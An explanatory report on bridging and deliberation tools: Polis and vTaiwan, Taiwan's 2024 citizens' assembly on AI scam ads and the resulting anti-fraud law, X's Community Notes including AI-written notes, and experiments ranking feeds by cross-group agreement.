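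So most of the table behind a large Polis map consists of averages rather than votes. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, considers this statistically crude and democratically questionable, because the software attributes to people opinions they never expressed. He adds that principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data. The consensus score uses only real votes, but it sorts them by group, and the groups come from the filled-in table. Small and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment of missing votes is "somewhat ad hoc". They also point out that early participants never see later statements unless they come back. In Gelauff's data, about 8.5 percent returned for a second session.

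Polis automatically records an "agree" vote for people on each statement they submit, on the assumption that they agree with it. Gelauff estimated authors' real positions from their other votes and found that in 18.5 percent of the cases he could score, the author probably disagreed with the statement. Some people may submit a view they oppose to see how others react.

Researchers in social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, have looked for a more principled way to handle incomplete votes. Halpern and colleagues begin with the simplest summary that Polis offers, a list of the statements with the most support. If 51 percent of participants agree with one set of statements and 49 percent with another, only the first set makes the list. Group-informed consensus does not solve this problem, because it would give both sets low scores and show readers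 only the statements that neither side minds, not what each side wants. Polis therefore also shows the statements typical of each group, but this does not mathematically guarantee that everyone is represented.

Halpern and colleagues propose such a guarantee, called "justified representation". If a summary has room for five statements, and at least a fifth of the participants all approve of the same statement, the summary must include a statement that at least one of them approves of. This modest demand is hard to meet when most votes are missing. Halpern and colleagues proved that if the organizers decide in advance which statements to show to whom, the number of participants they need can grow with at least the eleventh power of the number of statements. Doubling the statements could then require about 2,000 times as many participants. If the software instead chooses what to show each newcomer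 based on earlier votes, the number grows only slightly faster than the number of statements. Their method also produced representative summaries in tests on real data from Polis and Reddit.

Gelauff cites a 2024 randomized trial by Venkat that used a nationally representative sample. Participants felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice method than by the one from Polis.

### Unstable groups

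Any error in the groups carries over into the consensus score. In the example of statements X and Y, if other statements had divided people along a different line, the software might have formed two groups of 50, each with the same mixture of the original camps. X would then have 40 supporters in each group and a score of about 0.62, while Y would have 35 in each and a score of about 0.48, so X would win even though nobody had changed their vote on either statement.

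Gelauff found that the groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived, because the software saves time by starting each new calculation from the result of the previous one. The data that organizers can download contain only the last state, and he could not reproduce the published groups from them. When he calculated the number of groups from the final votes, he got the same number as Polis in 70 of 112 conversations, a larger one in 33 and a smaller one in nine. He does not claim that his numbers are better. But organizers and journalists often begin their reports with the number of groups, as if it were a finding about the public, and in more than a third of these conversations a reasonable alternative calculation gave a different number.

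The calculation also always produces at least two groups, even when participants broadly agree. Of the conversations for which Gelauff had a reported number of groups, three quarters ended with exactly two. Moats and Tseng doubt that the division in the Uber case was as sharp as it looked. On the developers' own plot, the participants form one long cloud with two poles, and many people in each group voted for statements popular in the other. Many of Uber's supposed opponents liked its prices and flexible jobs. Moats and Tseng suggest that these people opposed legalizing Uber in its existing form rather than Uber itself.

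Moats and Tseng also noticed that the software settled on two groups slightly before the statements turned into simple praise and criticism of Uber. Participants could see the groups on their screens, so the display may have encouraged them to take sides. The software may equally have picked up a split that was already forming, and Moats and Tseng accept that they cannot tell which from their data. The yes-or-no form of the original question could also have pushed people to take sides.

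### Who votes, and on what

The organizers of the Uber conversation invited taxi and Uber drivers and paid for Facebook advertisements to reach people of different regions and genders. Small and colleagues compare the turnout favorably with that of an opinion poll. But a poll's authority comes from how it selects people, and everyone in this conversation chose to take part, so the percentages describe the participants and not the Taiwanese public. The instruction that Polis was not for counting heads partly answers this objection, since a search for common ground needs every camp to take part, but not in its true proportion. The problem remains when a camp stays away altogether, because a group that never votes has no factor in the formula. A statement that would hurt that group can then still receive an excellent score.

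The opposite problem is people who vote more than once. Polis makes joining easy and usually identifies a participant by a cookie, a small file in the web browser, so someone who deletes it can return as a new person. That leaves an ordinary Polis conversation open to a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many. Gelauff excluded two of the 271 conversations in his wider collection because he doubted the integrity of the votes. This does not suggest that cheating has been common, but few of these conversations decided anything worth cheating over.

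Some evidence also supports the worry that bridging rewards bland statements. In Gelauff's collection, about 82 percent of statements drew more agreement than disagreement. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* left out every statement that more than half of voters approved, partly because such statements are "generally relatively weak".

The software has encouraged this in recent years. Since 2018 it has been designed to choose the next statement using a formula that favors new statements, statements that separate the groups and statements that people support. Gelauff calculated the strength of the last preference. Suppose two statements separate the groups equally well, but one has ten agreements and the other has ten disagreements. The software estimates their support at 11/12 and 1/12, a ratio of 11, and squares these estimates, so the popular statement is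 121 times as likely to come up next. A statement that gets mostly disagreements early on may rarely be shown again. From March 2025 to July 2026 a programming error switched this preference off by making every statement equally likely to come up, which may let researchers measure the preference's effect.

This formula did not exist when the Uber conversation took place, so it cannot explain the agreement there. A ministry learns little from some of that agreement, such as the statement that safety is the top priority, which almost anyone can accept. The demand for liability insurance was more informative because it named a duty and who should bear it, and many of Uber's supporters accepted it even though it imposed a cost on Uber. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) uses the term "bridging hypothesis" for the assumption that the statements with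 support across groups are the right ones to select. The hypothesis works best for statements like the one on insurance. There may be no such statement on a question where one group's gain is another's loss, such as how many taxi licenses to issue.

Organizers can reduce several of these problems without new software. Gelauff recommends that they decide in advance which statements to admit, consider a more secure login, and clean and analyze the complete data themselves after voting closes. The Polis team has also studied whether language models can help moderate and summarize conversations. None of these measures would bring in people who never heard of the consultation.

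### What became of vTaiwan

The early written record comes largely from insiders. Tang co-wrote *vTaiwan* (Hsiao, Lin and colleagues, 2018), the study that others cite most often. It presents vTaiwan as a way for citizens and government to reach "rough consensus" and draft laws for the digital economy, with the Uber case as the main example. Small and colleagues, who built the Polis software, use the same example. Moats and Tseng are independent, although a data scientist from the Polis company helped them reconstruct the daily groups. They are more skeptical about the two camps but agree that the results entered the process of revising the rules.

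g0v reported in 2018 that 26 cases had gone through the vTaiwan process by the end of February and that 80 percent of them, or about 21, had "led to some decisive government action". Government action can include a guideline or an official statement as well as a law. The cases ranged from online alcohol sales to the sharing of sexual images without consent. g0v was judging its own work, and volunteers and ministries had chosen issues on which they thought progress was possible, which may partly explain the high rate.

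Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, write that vTaiwan has engaged over 200,000 participants and contributed to 26 pieces of legislation. In 2018, however, 26 was the number of cases discussed, a fifth of which had led to no decisive action. The 200,000 participants probably include many who only watched a stream or visited a page, since the total comes to nearly 7,700 people per case, more than four times the number who voted on Uber.

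If the count was 26 in early 2018 and sources still cited 26 seven years later, vTaiwan cannot have handled many cases in between. Participedia's total of thirty issues also suggests this. The reasons for the decline are poorly documented, but some likely ones lie in the design of the process. No law required ministries to bring cases to vTaiwan or follow the results, so the process relied on ministers like Tsai, who left office in 2016. It also relied on unpaid work. A study on MODA's website describes g0v as volunteer-based and loosely structured, and a full vTaiwan case required months of research, moderation, meetings and transcription.

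The government launched its own platform, Join, in 2015. Small and colleagues call it the successor to vTaiwan and say half of Taiwan's citizens subscribe to it. Bertelsmann Stiftung treats the two as separate instruments, which is more accurate because they ran side by side and volunteers control only vTaiwan. In fork-and-merge terms, the government adopted online consultation but not the volunteers' longer and more demanding process.

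vTaiwan still runs occasional consultations. In December 2024 it and the organization that manages Taiwan's internet addresses asked what the country should consider when regulating AI, to gather views for a planned basic law on the subject. Yang and Bachmann, who helped to design the method, report that 104 people took part online and 44 in person. The organizers used Polis to find the statements on which the online participants were most divided. The people in the room then discussed those statements and marked their positions on a scale, so that everyone could see whether opinions had shifted. At about a sixteenth of the Uber turnout, the online vote can say little about the Taiwanese public. But the meeting put Polis to a use that depends less on numbers, which is to show a small group what it most needs to argue about.

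## Taiwan's 2024 citizens' assembly on AI scam advertisements

Anyone could join a vTaiwan consultation, so the results didn't show what the wider public thought. In March 2024, while Tang was still minister, MODA instead sent invitations at random and had several hundred people deliberate online for an afternoon. In *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down*, Tang (2025) recalls opening Facebook that month and seeing an AI-generated scam video of Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, giving investment advice in Mandarin. It was one of many such ads. In Tang's account, the ministry asked citizens what to do, parliament unanimously backed new laws within months, and "By 2025, the scam ads were gone." Taiwan did hold the assembly and pass the law, and it now has far fewer of these ads, but the evidence that the assembly caused either the law or the decline is weak.

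### An afternoon in 44 online rooms

The assembly's official subject was broader than scams. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' report, *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, participants discussed how large platforms should use AI to keep information trustworthy. One of the four topics was whether platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them more closely.

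The ministry sent 200,000 text messages to random mobile numbers from 111, a short code reserved for official messages, and received 1,760 valid replies. The organizers chose participants from these by lot to match the population's mix of gender, age and region. They also recruited people from digital and media companies. The assembly met on March 23, with 447 people in 44 groups of about ten. Twelve of the groups consisted of people who work in digital fields. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) reports that 436 people stayed throughout and completed surveys before and after.

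A university institute in Taiwan ran the event with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which supplied the software and the method, deliberative polling. In deliberative polling, organizers survey a sample of people, give them balanced information and time to talk, and then survey them again. Each group watched two short videos, discussed a set of policy options and agreed on two questions for a panel of experts.

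Stanford's software did the routine work of a chairperson by giving people turns to speak, limiting their time and encouraging quiet participants. It also produced a live transcript. Tang described the software as "like a robo-facilitator". Later accounts say that an AI system combined the groups' proposals the same day. The ministry's report does not describe this step, and soon after the event Tang mentioned AI analysis of the raw data only as an afterthought.

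Tang says that the participants mirrored the population by age, education, region and occupation, but the ministry's figures are inconsistent with this for education and work. About 88 percent had a college or graduate degree, and 93 percent needed a computer or the internet for their work, compared with the organizers' target of about 54 percent, which was meant to match the national workforce. The organizers weighted the results by gender, age and region, which could not correct for either imbalance. Fewer than one in a hundred text messages received a valid reply, so the participants were also unusually willing to spend an afternoon discussing AI. The sample was still much better than an open website would have produced, but it included few people with little education or digital experience, whose exposure to scams may be quite different.

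### Support before and after

The Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* refers readers to the ministry for details. The ministry published the share of participants who agreed with each statement after the discussion and how much that share had changed. The "before" figures below are calculated from those two numbers.

| Statement | Agreed before | Agreed after |
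|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should bear primary responsibility for it | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| The government should heavily fine platforms whose misuse of AI harms it | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| AI systems that violate the standards should stop running until corrected | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms should require users to label AI-generated content | 92.2% | 89.7% |
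| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyze content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

Support for strict rules was very high before the deliberation and usually fell a little afterward, but the disclosure of algorithms lost a third of its supporters. The ministry does not explain why, but participants may have learned that publishing an algorithm can help people evade it. Participants also got about half a question more right, on average, on the second knowledge test.

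The survey did not settle the choice between self-regulation and government supervision, even though this was the day's first topic. Of the respondents, 85.3 percent wanted platforms to have primary responsibility and 86.2 percent wanted the government to have it, so at least 71 percent must have agreed with both.

### Two versions of the proposals

According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The moda hosts online citizens' deliberative assembly for utilizing AI to promote information integrity*, participants wanted the public to help shape AI regulation, with penalties and fair enforcement. They also wanted platforms to identify doubtful content and offer reliable ways to verify it.

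Tang remembers much more specific ideas. Participants in one room wanted social media to label every advertisement "probably scam" unless someone with a trusted digital signature had signed it. Those in another thought that if a person lost seven million dollars to an unsigned investment scam, the platform should owe the full amount. A third group suggested slowing connections to TikTok's videos if the company ignored the liability rules, so that its business would go elsewhere without outright censorship. In another speech, Tang said a bundle of such policies had won "more than 85% approval".

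None of the survey questions in the ministry's report concerns signed advertisements, liability for victims' losses or slower connections. Several questions, including the one on fines, drew about 85 percent support, and Tang may be applying that figure to the whole set of proposals. The proposals may still have come from the assembly. The report lists related concerns from the groups, such as how to enforce penalties against foreign companies and whether fines would be smaller than the profits from breaking the rules. Individual rooms could easily have gone on to suggest liability or slower connections. But the published results do not show that an idea from one room of ten people had support in the other 43.

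### What the Act requires

The legislature passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act on July 12, 2024, and it took effect on July 31. The act covers banks, telephone companies and online shops as well as advertising platforms. MODA first applied its advertising rules to Google, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, LINE and TikTok, and added Threads in September 2025. *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, by the law firm Winkler Partners, describes the platforms' duties in enough detail to compare them with Tang's three proposals.

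| Proposal in Tang's account | Closest provision in the Act or its rules |
|---|---|
| Mark ads as probable scams unless digitally signed | Platforms must verify who places and pays for an ad and generally disclose both. A digital signature is one of several accepted methods, along with one-time passwords and bank account checks. |
| Make platforms liable for victims' full losses | A platform shares liability with the advertiser if it fails in its duties after learning of a suspected scam, such as removing the ad within 24 hours. |
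| Slow the connections of companies that refuse to comply | For serious or persistent violations, the government may restrict a platform's traffic or block access to it. |

All three ideas have a counterpart in the law, but the law changed each one. Platforms do not have to put a warning on unsigned ads. A victim can claim the whole loss from a platform that ignored a notice, but not from one that removed the ad in time. The power to slow connections is the closest match, but the same provision also allows complete blocking, which the participants in Tang's account wanted to avoid.

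The Act also requires a notice on any ad that shows an AI-generated likeness of a person. This provision is the one most clearly connected to the published survey, in which about nine in ten participants wanted labels on AI-generated content. But the survey question covered everything users post, while the Act covers only advertisements.

MODA's detailed rules took effect on November 30, 2024, and platforms had to verify and disclose advertisers' identities from January 1, 2025. In April, the police asked MODA to fine Meta over 15 scam ads. According to Taiwan News, they described an "endless loop" in which they reported ads, Meta removed them and the same ads came back. MODA issued its first fine on May 22, as Focus Taiwan reported in *MODA fines Meta NT$1 million for ad disclosure violation under anti-fraud act* (2025). Meta had to pay about US$33,000 because two Facebook ads did not show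 who had commissioned and funded them.

The fines have since grown. In August 2026, MODA fined Meta NT$5 million twice in one day, according to SETN's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成*. One fine concerned the notices on AI-generated likenesses, and the other Meta's handling of scam ads. Meta responded that it deals with more than 99 percent of cases within the time limit.

### What the assembly added

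The government was working on the problem well before the assembly. In 2023 Taiwan began requiring platforms to verify the advertisers of financial products. That October, Taipei Times (2023) reported on new police rules against investment ads that misused the names of famous people such as Jensen Huang. MODA started scanning platforms for scam ads in December. On March 22, 2024, the day before the assembly, the Interior Ministry said it was drafting a special anti-fraud law and would send it to the legislature in late April, according to Taipei Times.

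This timetable makes it unlikely that the assembly sped up the law. The Cabinet approved the bill on May 9, more than a week after the Interior Ministry had hoped to have it in the legislature.

It is harder to say whether the assembly changed the bill's content. The Interior Ministry was collecting proposals from other ministries, so MODA could have passed on what the participants said. Taipei Times (2024) reported from a press conference Tang attended that by May 9 the bill provided for slower connections and required foreign platforms to have a legal representative in Taiwan. Either idea may already have been in the draft before March 23. MODA claimed less than Tang does, writing in its report only that the results "correspond to" the Cabinet's draft.

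The assembly's most plausible contribution was legitimacy. The governing party had lost its majority in the January election and needed opposition votes. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) could also use the results in its talks with the companies. On April 17 it discussed detection tools and language model testing with Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. MODA said Meta and OpenAI had provisionally agreed to submit models for evaluation. Participants' trust in MODA rose nine points, to 68 percent.

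An ordinary poll would have shown legislators that people wanted platforms fined, since 90 percent of the participants agreed before the discussion began. The deliberation also showed that most of them still agreed after hearing the arguments against fines. That could matter for a controversial law, but few people defend scammers, and an opposition legislator was already pressing the premier about AI-generated videos. Tang's main evidence that the assembly made a difference is that the law passed after it.

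### Fewer scam ads, with some doubts

Fear of fines seems to have changed Meta's behavior. Reuters reported, based on internal Meta documents about fraud (Carrier Management, 2025), that Taiwan asked the company in 2023 to verify financial advertisers. Meta asked for more time and then did too little to satisfy the regulators, who demanded that it verify all advertisers or pay $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan and that leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. The company rushed to comply before the deadline.

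*United Against Fraud* (2026), from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA), reports that detected ads impersonating someone fell from 38,139 in the worst week of 2024 to an average of about 670 a week in June 2026. High-risk investment ads fell from 77,484 a week to 388. Comparing the worst week with a month's weekly average exaggerates the decline, but the choice of weeks alone cannot explain a drop of 98 or 99 percent. The figures also include only ads that MODA's own scanner recognizes, so they miss ads from scammers who learn to avoid it.

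In Meta's tests, verification itself had a smaller effect. It immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29 percent in the places that required it, including Taiwan. The rest of the decline in MODA's figures may come from its scanning, from public reports and quick removals, or from scammers who gave up on Taiwan or changed methods.

Scam ads have not disappeared. King of Computer Media's *Meta announced its anti-fraud results in Taiwan* (2026) reports that Meta removed over 3.1 million in Taiwan between January and mid-July 2026, or roughly 110,000 a week. MODA puts Meta's total since March 2024 at 10.9 million. These figures imply about 350,000 removals a month until the end of 2025 and nearly 480,000 a month since. They are consistent with MODA's scans, because Meta's systems may catch most of the ads before the scanner or anyone else sees them, but they suggest that scammers are still trying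 hard to reach people in Taiwan.

Financial losses are a better measure of harm, and they have fallen too. Police figures show 43 percent fewer reported cases in July 2026 than in August 2024, and 71 percent lower losses. The advertising rules do not explain the whole decline, because the same Act lets banks restrict suspicious accounts and makes telephone companies cut off suspicious roaming cards. Meanwhile, police data from August 2026 show that scams using ordinary posts and single-page shopping sites rose by 56 percent, and losses from them rose by 733 percent. Posts are not advertisements, so nobody has to verify who paid for them, and some scammers have probably switched to them for that reason.

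### Blocked ads in other countries

Some of the fraud that the law kept out of Taiwan went to other countries, which Reuters attributed largely to Meta's own advertising system. For example, if a scammer pays to show a fake investment ad in Taiwan, India and Brazil without proving who they are, the system blocks the ad in Taiwan and shows it more often in India and Brazil. A Meta document from March 2025 said that revenue from blocked ads was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and that the harm would move in the same way. Meta therefore lost little money by obeying Taiwan's law.

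A reporter's experiment in Taipei Times (2025) is consistent with this. Meta's system offered the reporter the United States, Britain, the European Union, India and Brazil as targets for test ads, but not Taiwan or Singapore, which both require verification. In December 2026 the European Commission said it had found "millions of these deceptive advertisements" on Facebook and Instagram, according to CNA's *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads* (2026). It is not known how many of them would otherwise have run in Taiwan. Meta's staff concluded that verification would only move scams elsewhere unless the company applied it everywhere. They estimated that doing so would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8 percent of revenue. Meta decided to introduce verification only where the law required it.

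### MODA since Tang's departure

Tang left the ministry in May 2024, the month the Cabinet approved the bill. MODA, which had already held assemblies on AI models in 2023, had called the 2024 assembly a success and promised more events like it, but there is little sign that it kept the promise. In its public statements about fraud in July and September 2026, MODA describes cooperation with platforms, advertisers and police but does not mention public deliberation. In the September statement, it says that it regularly consults the four main platform companies and gives them information about new kinds of fraud, which they use to train their detection systems. Further changes to the Act, which a legislative committee approved in December 2025, originated in recommendations by officials.

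The public now takes part mainly by reporting scams on a website that MODA opened in September 2024. By July 2026 it had received 1.1 million reports, about half of which officials confirmed as fraud. Eight people had each sent in more than 10,000. Reporting is a useful form of info defense and is open to far more people than an assembly, but it gives them no say over the rules. In 2024 the assembly's participants had asked whether fines would be high enough to outweigh the profits from breaking the law. Meta had estimated that before the new law, ads worth $342 million a year in Taiwan broke its rules. It paid about $590,000 in fines in 2025. According to SETN's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*, opposition legislators complained at a press conference in September 2026 that the fines averaged only about $1,000 per case, and called on MODA to use the legal maximum of NT$100 million.

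## Community Notes and ranking by cross-group agreement

Taiwan's advertising rules do not cover ordinary posts. On X, users can correct those through Community Notes, the largest system yet to use bridging. X, then called Twitter, started it as a pilot in January 2021. Almost 1.3 million people have enrolled, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. The record of Community Notes is useful evidence of how info defense works in the highly adversarial settings Buterin had in mind.

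### How X decides which notes to show

A contributor who finds a post misleading writes a short note and links to a source. Other contributors rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. To join, people need a verified phone number and an account more than six months old. They start by rating notes, and can write their own only after their ratings have matched the notes' final outcomes often enough. This requirement keeps out careless newcomers, but it also rewards people for guessing the outcome instead of giving their own opinion.

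X's software then looks for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings under this formula:

Predicted rating = constant + rater term + note term + (rater position × note position)

The constant reflects the general level of ratings, and the rater term is high for people who rate generously. The software works out each rater's and note's position on a single line from the ratings alone, without any information about people's politics. Raters who tend to rate alike get similar positions. If a rater and a note are on the same side of zero, the product of their positions is positive and raises the predicted rating. If they are on opposite sides, it lowers the prediction. The note term is the helpfulness that neither generosity nor a shared viewpoint explains. Only this term counts toward showing the note, and the threshold is 0.4, according to Indicator.

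Suppose 50 people rate two notes. Forty belong to one camp, with a position of +1, and ten belong to another, with a position of −1. The constant is 0.2, and nobody is unusually generous or strict.

| | "Helpful" in the camp of 40 | "Helpful" in the camp of 10 | Average rating | Note position | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 40 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Note B | 28 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 |

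For note A, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 in the large camp and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 in the small one, which matches the ratings. Note A has the higher average, but X would show only note B. The real calculation also penalizes large values, and it penalizes the note term more heavily than the positions, so the software attributes praise to a shared viewpoint wherever it can.

In *Prosocial Media*, Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) call the Polis rule of multiplying the groups' support "largely ad hoc" and consider Community Notes better grounded in statistics. But Community Notes places people on a single line. If a dispute divides them in some other way, for example between two neighboring countries, their positions on that line are a poor guide to who is agreeing with whom.

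### What happens after a note appears

Readers share a post much less once it carries a note. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X, review the main studies in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). Slaughter and colleagues compared each post with similar posts without notes and found that reposts fell by 46 percent after a note appeared. Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced spread by 62 percent on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) reports that an earlier test on X found a smaller effect, of up to 34 percent. As the paper's title suggests, authors do not lose followers over a note.

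A note cannot affect reposts made before it appears, and an analysis in the public comments to Meta's Oversight Board (2025) found that notes appear too slowly. Suppose a false post would collect a total of 1,000 reposts, 750 of them before its note appears. Cutting the other 250 by 46 percent prevents 115 reposts, or about 12 percent of the total. To reduce this problem, X announced a pilot of faster note scoring in November 2025, and in July 2026 its owner, Elon Musk, said it would message users about posts that receive a note, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*.

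The notes that X shows are usually accurate, at least on some subjects. Allen and colleagues examined notes about Covid vaccines and found 97 percent of them entirely accurate. Vaccines are a favorable case because there is plenty of medical evidence to link to, so the result does not show that notes about elections or wars are equally reliable.

### Why most notes never appear

The share of contributors' notes that X showed fell from 13.1 percent in March 2024 to 8.2 percent by May 2025, according to Indicator. DiResta (2026), writing in *Briefing* with two Indicator journalists, reported that 88 percent of all notes had the status "Needs More Ratings" in October 2026, meaning they were neither accepted nor rejected.

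Many notes stay undecided because too few people have rated them, not only because raters disagree. A note effectively needs at least ten ratings before X will show it, and Miller and colleagues found that 54 percent of the undecided notes had fewer. More raters could clear some of this backlog without any change to the formula.

More raters would not help much with the most partisan claims. DiResta, who has studied election rumors for several election cycles, gives an example in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). While the Associated Press was updating its count in the Los Angeles mayoral election, an influencer took screenshots of the changing numbers and presented them as evidence of fraud against the candidate Spencer Pratt. Musk helped spread the claim. California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials all disputed it. Both people and AI systems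 wrote notes, but none won enough support from raters on both sides of the political divide.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, examined X posts that made false claims about the November 2026 midterm elections. Only 13 of the posts carried a note, and 93.1 percent did not, according to eNCA's *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). These figures imply a sample of about 190 posts. At least four of the false claims came from Musk, and none of those had a note. NewsGuard chose the posts, so the percentage is not an estimate for all election falsehoods. It does show that false posts often get no note on the subjects where a manipulator would most like to mislead people.

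### A small and shrinking group of writers

More than 280,000 people have written at least one note, but Indicator reports that the most active 1 percent of writers produced almost a third of all helpful notes in 2024, and the top 7.5 percent produced half. Between 30,000 and 40,000 people wrote a note in a typical month that year, and the number mostly declined in 2025. Among people who started in the first half of 2023, 63 percent were still writing six months later, compared with 44 percent of those who started in the second half of 2024.

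The low share of notes shown may be discouraging people from writing more. The study behind these figures compared newcomers whose first note scored just above 0.4, the threshold for being shown, with those whose first note scored just below it. The two groups' notes were probably about equally good, but the newcomers whose notes X showed were 5 percent more likely to write again. An effect this small cannot account for most of the decline.

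A small group of raters is also easier to outvote. The Tow Center, a journalism research center at Columbia University, found that Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers, had asked them to rate a note as unhelpful. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes*, the note corrected a baseless story that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin shots. The note reached "helpful" status in about three hours and lost it about a day after the channel's appeal. The Tow Center found at least twenty more such appeals from this channel and one other. The timing does not prove that the subscribers caused the change, since notes can also lose their status as ordinary ratings come in.

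The formula protects better against the display of false notes than against the suppression of true ones. Attackers who want X to show a false note must win over people on both sides, or spend months building up accounts that seem to belong to both. To suppress a true note, they only need one side to reject it.

### AI-written notes

On September 2, 2025, X admitted the first AI program that writes notes. Anyone can apply to run one. The programs receive posts that users have requested notes on or asked Grok, X's chatbot, to fact-check. A new program first submits 50 trial notes, which X checks automatically for broken links, abuse and opinionated wording. AI programs cannot rate notes, so people still decide which ones appear.

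The largest of these programs is X's Community Writer, which Miller and colleagues built and describe. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note, and the program skips most of the rest. Two versions of Grok research the remaining posts and write drafts, and other models reject drafts that seem weak or badly sourced. After submission, another model checks the incoming ratings every minute and deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings. Over four weeks in June 2026, the program produced about 240,000 drafts and submitted about 40,000, of which about 3,600 appeared on X. These made up 52 percent of the notes X showed but used only 22 percent of contributors' ratings.

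In September 2026, X showed 86 percent more notes a day than a year earlier, before AI programs could take part. Miller and colleagues describe the AI notes as an addition to human ones, and among posts with a helpful note, 42 percent had only AI notes and 30 percent only human ones. But DiResta found that X's own six accounts wrote 55 percent of the helpful notes that month. All other writers together therefore produced about 84 notes for every 100 that appeared a year earlier. AI has greatly increased the total. People are contributing less than before, though they may have been leaving anyway.

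DiResta argues that X has taken back much of the power Community Notes was supposed to give users. Miller and colleagues answer that the Community Writer follows the same rules as every other AI program, that its code is public and that raters still make the final decision. These points are true, but raters can only choose among notes someone has written. X's accounts also have practical advantages, since an outsider would have to pay for Grok and for access to X's data.

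X raises the programs' daily allowance of notes when a larger share of their notes are rated helpful, so their operators have little reason to attempt claims on which the two sides will probably disagree. X also trained one of its two Grok writers on what contributors had found helpful. That should make its notes clearer and better sourced, but it rewards the writer for persuading raters, who may find an inaccurate note helpful.

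### Meta and the fact-checkers

In 2025, Meta stopped working with professional fact-checkers in the United States and introduced its own notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the program's dependence on fact-checkers in different languages, confirms that Meta also uses bridging. According to the Oversight Board's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), Meta's contributors must include exactly one link in each note and cannot add notes to advertisements. The system would therefore not have helped against the scam ads in Taiwan.

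In September 2026, Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Meta's *Community Notes* says the company will stop using fact-checkers in its test countries once it is confident in the product. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, does not consider notes an adequate replacement.

The board has a good argument, because volunteers often rely on professional work. Zhao and Naaman, in a study Miller and colleagues also cite, found that community notes are faster than professional fact-checks but tend to build on them when the falsehood is common. AI does not remove this dependence. DiResta runs her own AI note writer for election rumors and found that many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so her program often has to wait until a reporter or fact-checker publishes what an election official has already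 said. If platforms stop paying for fact-checks, note writers may have less to link to.

TikTok has launched a similar feature. YouTube says it is doing the same, but Indicator could not find any of YouTube's notes in ordinary use.

### Ranking whole feeds

Community notes don't change the order of the feed, which platforms mostly choose to keep people clicking and watching. In *Prosocial Media*, Weyl, Tang and colleagues propose using agreement across groups to rank the feed itself. They take their standard from the Hutchins Commission, which set out principles for the American press in 1947. In their reading, the commission wanted news to consist of what a diverse society could agree on, and opinion pages to represent its disagreements fairly. They call the first goal "bridging" and the second "balancing".

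The platform would first identify communities from memberships that people declare or from patterns in what they like and share. In a hospital where nurses and managers are arguing about night shifts, an explanation of the new schedule that both sides find accurate would rank high because it bridges the hospital's main division. A nurse's complaint and a manager's defense would each get a fair share of attention. Each post would also carry a label showing which communities accept it and which it divides. Weyl and colleagues think such labels matter because people often mistake a post that is popular in their own circle for one that everybody accepts.

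Weyl and colleagues would also change how platforms earn money. Individuals and communities would pay subscriptions to give more weight to the content they value, and advertisers could target a community only with its consent. The hospital might pay for posts that help its staff work together, much as companies already pay for office software. Rich communities could then buy more influence over the feed than poor ones. Weyl and colleagues would subsidize new and underserved communities, but someone would have to decide which communities deserve the money. They also acknowledge that platforms may struggle to tell real communities from fake ones.

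*Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) left open how far bridging conflicts with keeping users engaged. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, including Thorburn, 2026) has since provided some evidence from a large experiment. The researchers recruited 9,386 people in the United States who installed a browser extension that could change their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned each person to a control group or to one of five ranking methods, and ran the experiment for six months around the 2024 presidential election. They measured polarization by asking how warmly people felt toward each party and how comfortable they would be with friends from the other side.

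| Ranking method | What it changed | Change in polarization, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not statistically significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | Not statistically significant |
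| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both parties' supporters should value | Not statistically significant |
| Add News | Added articles from credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 |

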